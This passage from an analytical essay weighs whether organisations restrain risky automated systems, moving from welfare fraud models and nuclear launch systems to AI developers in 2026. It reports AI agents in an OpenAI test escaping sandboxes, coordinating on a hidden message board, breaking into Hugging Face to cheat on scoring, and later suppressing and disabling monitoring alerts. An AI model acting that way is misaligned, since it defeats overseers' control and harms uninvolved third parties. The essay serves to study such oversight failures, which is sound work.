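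DWP has more closely examined another of its models, which looks for fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but that the department had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". The public learned of the analysis through a freedom of information request. DWP itself published a later assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which is a clear improvement.

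Other figures remain hard to get. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many of the referrals were upheld and how the results differed between groups. The department gave none of these numbers in its answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), but stated that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. A month later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making every decision. Both statements can be true because a review is not a fraud investigation, but a claimant whom the model wrongly selects still has to go through the review.

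### Amsterdam and other cancelled systems

A fair sample also has to include systems that organisations tried and gave up. Amsterdam's Smart Check is one of the best examples. After the Dutch childcare scandal, the city set out to build a fairer model for identifying welfare applications that needed investigation. MIT Technology Review, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025.

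The city's developers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect. Tests on past cases still showed that it wrongly flagged too many people with a migration background. The developers adjusted the weight of the training examples, and the difference shrank. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for three months. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November, having spent about half a million euros.

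Amsterdam did almost everything that the caution assumption predicts. It tested in real conditions, kept the trial small and stopped when the results were poor, even though it had already spent the money. Circumstances encouraged this caution, because the national scandal had made Dutch politicians very wary of biased fraud models, and a council representing welfare recipients opposed the project. Amsterdam is good evidence that organisations learn from a public disaster nearby, but weaker evidence of how a city would have behaved ten years earlier.

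*Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems*, a 2022 study by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. In about half of the cases, the agency stopped partly because it doubted that the system worked. Campaigners, journalists and lawsuits also contributed to many of the decisions, often in the same case. Some agencies stopped during planning or a pilot, but many stopped only after the system had affected people.

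The 61 cases have their own selection effect. Researchers can find a cancellation only if somebody announced or reported it, so they probably missed many quiet decisions to drop a weak idea. These omissions make organisations look less careful than they are and exaggerate the role of outside pressure, because protests and lawsuits make news.

The Dutch inventory of 2024 is less vulnerable to this problem because it drew on organisations' own answers about which systems they had stopped. They named 141, but a stopped system is evidence of caution only if someone stopped it because of a risk or a bad result. By the organisations' own account, 82 of these systems (58%) had worked as well as expected or better, and some ended for reasons such as a lack of staff to develop them further.

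Agencies do not always say why they retire a system. The systems that Homeland Security retired in 2026 included ICE's "Hurricane Score", which rated from one to five how likely a person was to abscond while their immigration case was pending. ICE had used it since February 2019. A Brookings researcher told FedScoop that it probably had not helped as intended. If so, ICE took about seven years to act on the problem, whereas Amsterdam acted after a three-month trial.

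Stopping a system can have drawbacks too. The Netherlands Court of Audit noted in 2022 that when the country's Social Insurance Bank withdrew an algorithm for assessing applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An organisation that keeps an imperfect system may therefore have weighed the alternatives, provided it knows how imperfect the system is.

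### Who decides on a nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons are the most important example of restraint. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so during the Cold War both superpowers had a military reason to automate their response. As far as outsiders know, no nuclear state has ever let a computer order a launch by itself. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keeping people in control of such decisions.

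False alarms gave them good reason. In November 1979 data from a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens as a Soviet attack, and the following June a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably misled the satellite. Petrov's job was to pass on warnings, not to launch missiles, so his superiors might have caught the mistake if he had not.

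The view that organisations take more care when they bear the risk themselves explains this restraint well. A leader who launched by mistake would probably lose their own cities in the reply, so almost none of the risk falls only on outsiders. Leaders also have a political reason not to let anyone else, including their own generals, make the decision. Missiles on submarines would survive a surprise attack, which removes much of the pressure to respond within minutes.

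The Soviet Union feared that an American strike could kill its leaders before they could give an order. Its answer was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on interviews with Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on it:

1. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether it could still reach the military command.
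3. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
4. If those officers decided to go ahead, they launched special rockets that flew over the country and radioed launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. Perimeter is still a partial exception, because sensors helped to determine whether junior officers received the power to start a nuclear war. Those officers would have been cut off from their superiors and had little means of checking the machine's output, roughly like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Yarynich nevertheless thought the system made war less likely, because a leader who was unsure about a warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real.

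The sample for nuclear launch is also small, since only about ten states have ever had nuclear weapons. It also has an unusual selection effect. If a false alarm had led to a full-scale nuclear war, there might be few people left to study the record, so the absence of such a war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Near misses are more informative, because people could have recorded them whether strong safeguards or luck prevented a war.

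## Does the record apply to the companies building advanced AI?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, resemble nuclear states in that a large enough failure would hurt their own leaders along with everybody else. This is one of several reasons to think that welfare agencies and trading firms are a poor guide to how AI developers will behave. Other differences suggest that the danger is greater than the record indicates.

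### Reasons to expect more care

AI developers warn the public about the dangers of their software, whereas Knight Capital and Boeing did not realise how dangerous theirs was. In the prospectus for its first public share sale, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and the company had a safety team before it had a product.

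However, a company can give a sincere general warning about human extinction and still overlook a particular fault, such as a gap in its own test environment.

Developers also have more to lose than most of the organisations in the record. Anthropic was worth about $1 trillion in late November 2026, so it could in principle pay for 200 disasters costing $5 billion each. If a disaster cost more than the company could pay, its leaders might well be among the victims. This argument does not cover harm to outsiders that no court makes the developer pay for.

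The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards each ability requires. Robodebt's designers wrote nothing comparable. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking the law, which the company denied. Outsiders can at least check a company's conduct against its published framework.

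### Reasons to expect less

Australian officials decided to launch Robodebt, and a minister could have stopped it. A general-purpose model can spread without such a decision because, as the AI Futures Project pointed out, individuals can adopt it on their own. The same model can help a student with an essay and help officers plan a war, as Claude did within the Pentagon's Maven system. The developer can't test every use people will find for its model, and those people may not test it at all.

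AI failures may also spread further. Robodebt could harm only people who had claimed Australian benefits, and Knight's technicians could have disconnected the faulty router if they had known which system was at fault. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, can affect organisations that never chose to use it if it has internet access. And a capable system may look safer in tests than it is in use, which is part of Carlsmith's argument about deployment.

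These differences pull in opposite directions, so what the companies did in 2025 and 2026 is better evidence than any comparison with older machines.

### Models that developers held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company decided not to offer it to the public. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

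This is the clearest case of restraint by an AI developer, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. Anthropic found a specific danger in testing, limited who could use the model and gave up sales. It gave up less than it might seem, since the partners were valuable customers and the announcement brought a lot of publicity. But the company could have had those customers and that publicity while also selling the model to everyone else.

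Holding a model back mainly gives people more time to prepare. OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), expects that other companies' models, including ones that anybody can download, will soon be about as good at hacking as its own.

OpenAI also had models that it did not intend to release, including a research-only model it calls Internal Model 1. Keeping a model from customers protects against misuse by them, but not against what the model might do while the developer is running it.

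### Grok's 16 hours

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI updated Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on his social network, X. Grok then began posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. xAI later apologised and said the update, which was live for about 16 hours, had included old instructions that made Grok imitate the posts it was replying to, even extremist ones, and told it not to worry about offending people.

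A few hours of trials on real posts would probably have exposed the problem, so xAI was careless before the launch. It stopped fairly quickly afterwards, as people who expect organisations to be careful would predict when harm is public and easy to trace to the software.

The commercial consequences were mild. On 14 July, less than a week after the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials had presumably been negotiating it for some time, and it did not put Grok in charge of anything. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor expect customers to penalise careless developers, and this very large customer did not postpone its announcement.

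### The break-in at Hugging Face

A year later, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to communicate, had exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most seem to have been trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test so that they could cheat.

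No one at OpenAI told the agents to do this, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company did not know it was happening. OpenAI's own timeline shows that it had many chances to find out.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After an outage, security staff opened an incident, closed some of the gaps and later let testing resume |
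| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in it |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sightings and the decision to stop the tests. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, because nobody had told them about the earlier observations. Knight Capital likewise had no procedure for acting on its early warnings. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI made the connection.

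OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented the attack, but it left them out of the tests. These were the protective instructions, filters and automatic check on risky actions that its models run with when customers use them. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get reduced the model's tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems by a factor of more than 100.

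Those protections were left out for a sensible reason. The tests were meant to show how dangerous the models could be, so that OpenAI could decide which safeguards a public release would need. The company would learn little about how well a model could attack if the model refused to do so.

That reason does not apply to monitoring, since watching an agent doesn't make it less capable. OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning and flagged misconduct, and used it on many of its training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with the incident in mind. But some of the agents had written plainly that they were attacking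 another company without permission, and a few refused to take part for that reason, so there was plenty of evidence for even an imperfect monitor to detect.

The design of the test added to the danger. It contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these may have been impossible, yet the agents had little reason to give up. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Checking for tasks that no model could solve would have taken very little effort.

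Pinker argued that sensible people test a machine before giving it control. OpenAI was testing these agents when they caused the harm. It had never meant to give them authority over anything outside a sandbox, unlike the owners of Robodebt and MCAS, who deliberately gave those systems power over people. But testing a very capable agent is also a way of using it, so the test needs its own limits, monitoring and means of stopping.

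### How good the evidence is

Most of what outsiders know about these safeguards comes from OpenAI. The METR investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company and read about 1,300 records of what individual agents did. But the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repairs (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI chose the dates the investigators would cover and could remove unpublished information from their report. METR took no payment and stands by its findings, though it admits that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing.

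A company is likely to describe its own failure favourably, so OpenAI's admissions are more convincing than its reassurances. Its most important admission is that it did not run its monitors on the tests.

OpenAI was probably not unusual. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agent misconduct across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. This could mean that the whole industry is careless, or that nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably. Both explanations fit OpenAI's account, because the agents used previously unknown software flaws and the company left known precautions unused.

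### OpenAI's response and California's lawsuit

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. It also moved staff to security and safety work. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. It expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

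These measures were expensive, and no court had ordered them. They resemble what Waymo's admirers would hope for, except that they came after the damage. Monitoring will not solve the problem either. OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

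California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The lawsuit alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI deliberately left out protections while testing, and that it ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI told it that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but refused to give details of every incident. OpenAI replied that it has investigated openly, published its findings and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

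A court has yet to decide who is right. OpenAI's account supports the claims about missing protections and early signs, but not the claim that its leaders understood those signs at the time. What the leaders understood affects whether the company was reckless or badly organised. As with Robodebt, though, they could have found out by asking colleagues who already knew.

The case also tests who bears the losses from OpenAI's experiments. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from them. Hugging Face had to deal with an attack by agents it had never agreed to host, a clear example of an externality. California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, far too little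 to change how a company of OpenAI's size behaves. But the court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to change the practices and give up the profits from them. Those orders could greatly increase the company's share of the loss.

### Agents that can spend money

While OpenAI was repairing its research systems, it was also giving agents more to do in public. In September 2026 it launched personal agents called Dots for its higher-paying subscribers, and on 2 December it opened them to $20-a-month subscribers. Fortune reports that a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on its own initiative, through the accounts its user has connected. Meta has a competing product called Muse. Meta's chief executive told investors in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half.

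A Dot isn't comparable to the research model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI gives its customers the protections it left out of its tests, and a Dot's authority is limited because it can use only one person's accounts. OpenAI was also cautious in starting with a smaller group of subscribers, but it expanded to the $20 plan in less than three months, whereas Waymo took years to add a few cities.

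Each user decides alone how much authority to give these agents, usually without any way to test them on realistic cases first, and some will grant far more than others. Users have a reason to be careful about mistaken purchases, since they bear most of the loss, but a mistaken email may harm the recipient, who had no say in how much authority the agent got. Millions of small decisions like these don't go through the committees, budgets and contracts that slow down a hospital or a government department.

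### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework in which it promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that its safeguards were good enough for them. This was a rare commitment to accept a large loss before any harm had happened. In February 2026 the company replaced it with a weaker one.

Anthropic's explanation was that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone while rivals raced ahead. The new framework separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under it, Anthropic promises regular public reports on risk and keeps a narrower commitment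 to delay development if it is leading the race and considers the risk of a catastrophe significant.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable up to a point. A pause by one company out of several may prevent very little, and worse models could replace its own. But every competitor can reason the same way, and then none of them pauses, as the incentives view predicts.

The change also weakens the case for trusting published frameworks. Anthropic wrote a demanding rule when following it required little sacrifice, and relaxed it as the sacrifice grew. Citigroup did something similar when it raised a trading limit during the turmoil of March 2020. Anthropic at least announced and explained its change, so outsiders could object.

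*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, objects that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitments to pause and lobbied to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

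Anthropic answers that it wants a "race to the top", in which it pushes others to compete on safety by showing that a careful company can succeed. The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is good evidence for that, though the abandoned promise counts against it. Investors did not seem to mind the accusation, since the share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record.

The signatories include safety researchers, ethicists and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they are unlikely to share one view of the danger. Some also have commercial interests in AI, including a co-founder of Hugging Face and a co-founder of xAI who now runs another company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* singles out Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, but acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. The statement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is less careful than its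 rivals.

Pinker could have signed without changing his mind about the machines since 2019, because someone can think Anthropic's warnings are exaggerated and still object to how the company uses them. But his earlier argument relied on the good sense of the people who build AI, which is hard to rely on while calling some of the most prominent of them reckless.

### Could competitors slow down together?

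If Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise is right, the obvious remedy is for the main developers to slow down at the same time, so that each gives up much less to its rivals. But under competition law, courts and regulators are suspicious of agreements between companies to hold back a product, because these usually raise prices or deprive customers of something better.

In September 2026 subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

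The lawsuit may fail, since saying publicly that a slowdown would be good is very different from agreeing on one. It could still discourage cautious companies, whose lawyers now have a concrete reason to advise them against even discussing a joint pause. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on this problem. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. An exemption would be risky because companies could use safety talks to protect themselves from smaller competitors.

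Altman's point holds for many of the precautions in the record. OpenAI did not need its rivals' consent to monitor its own tests, pass on a warning from May or remove tasks that no model could solve. Competition may have made staff hurry, but none of these steps would have shrunk the company's lead much. A long pause in training is different, because how much ground a company loses depends on what everyone else does. Companies could pause together only if regulators told them what they may agree on, or if governments ordered the pause.
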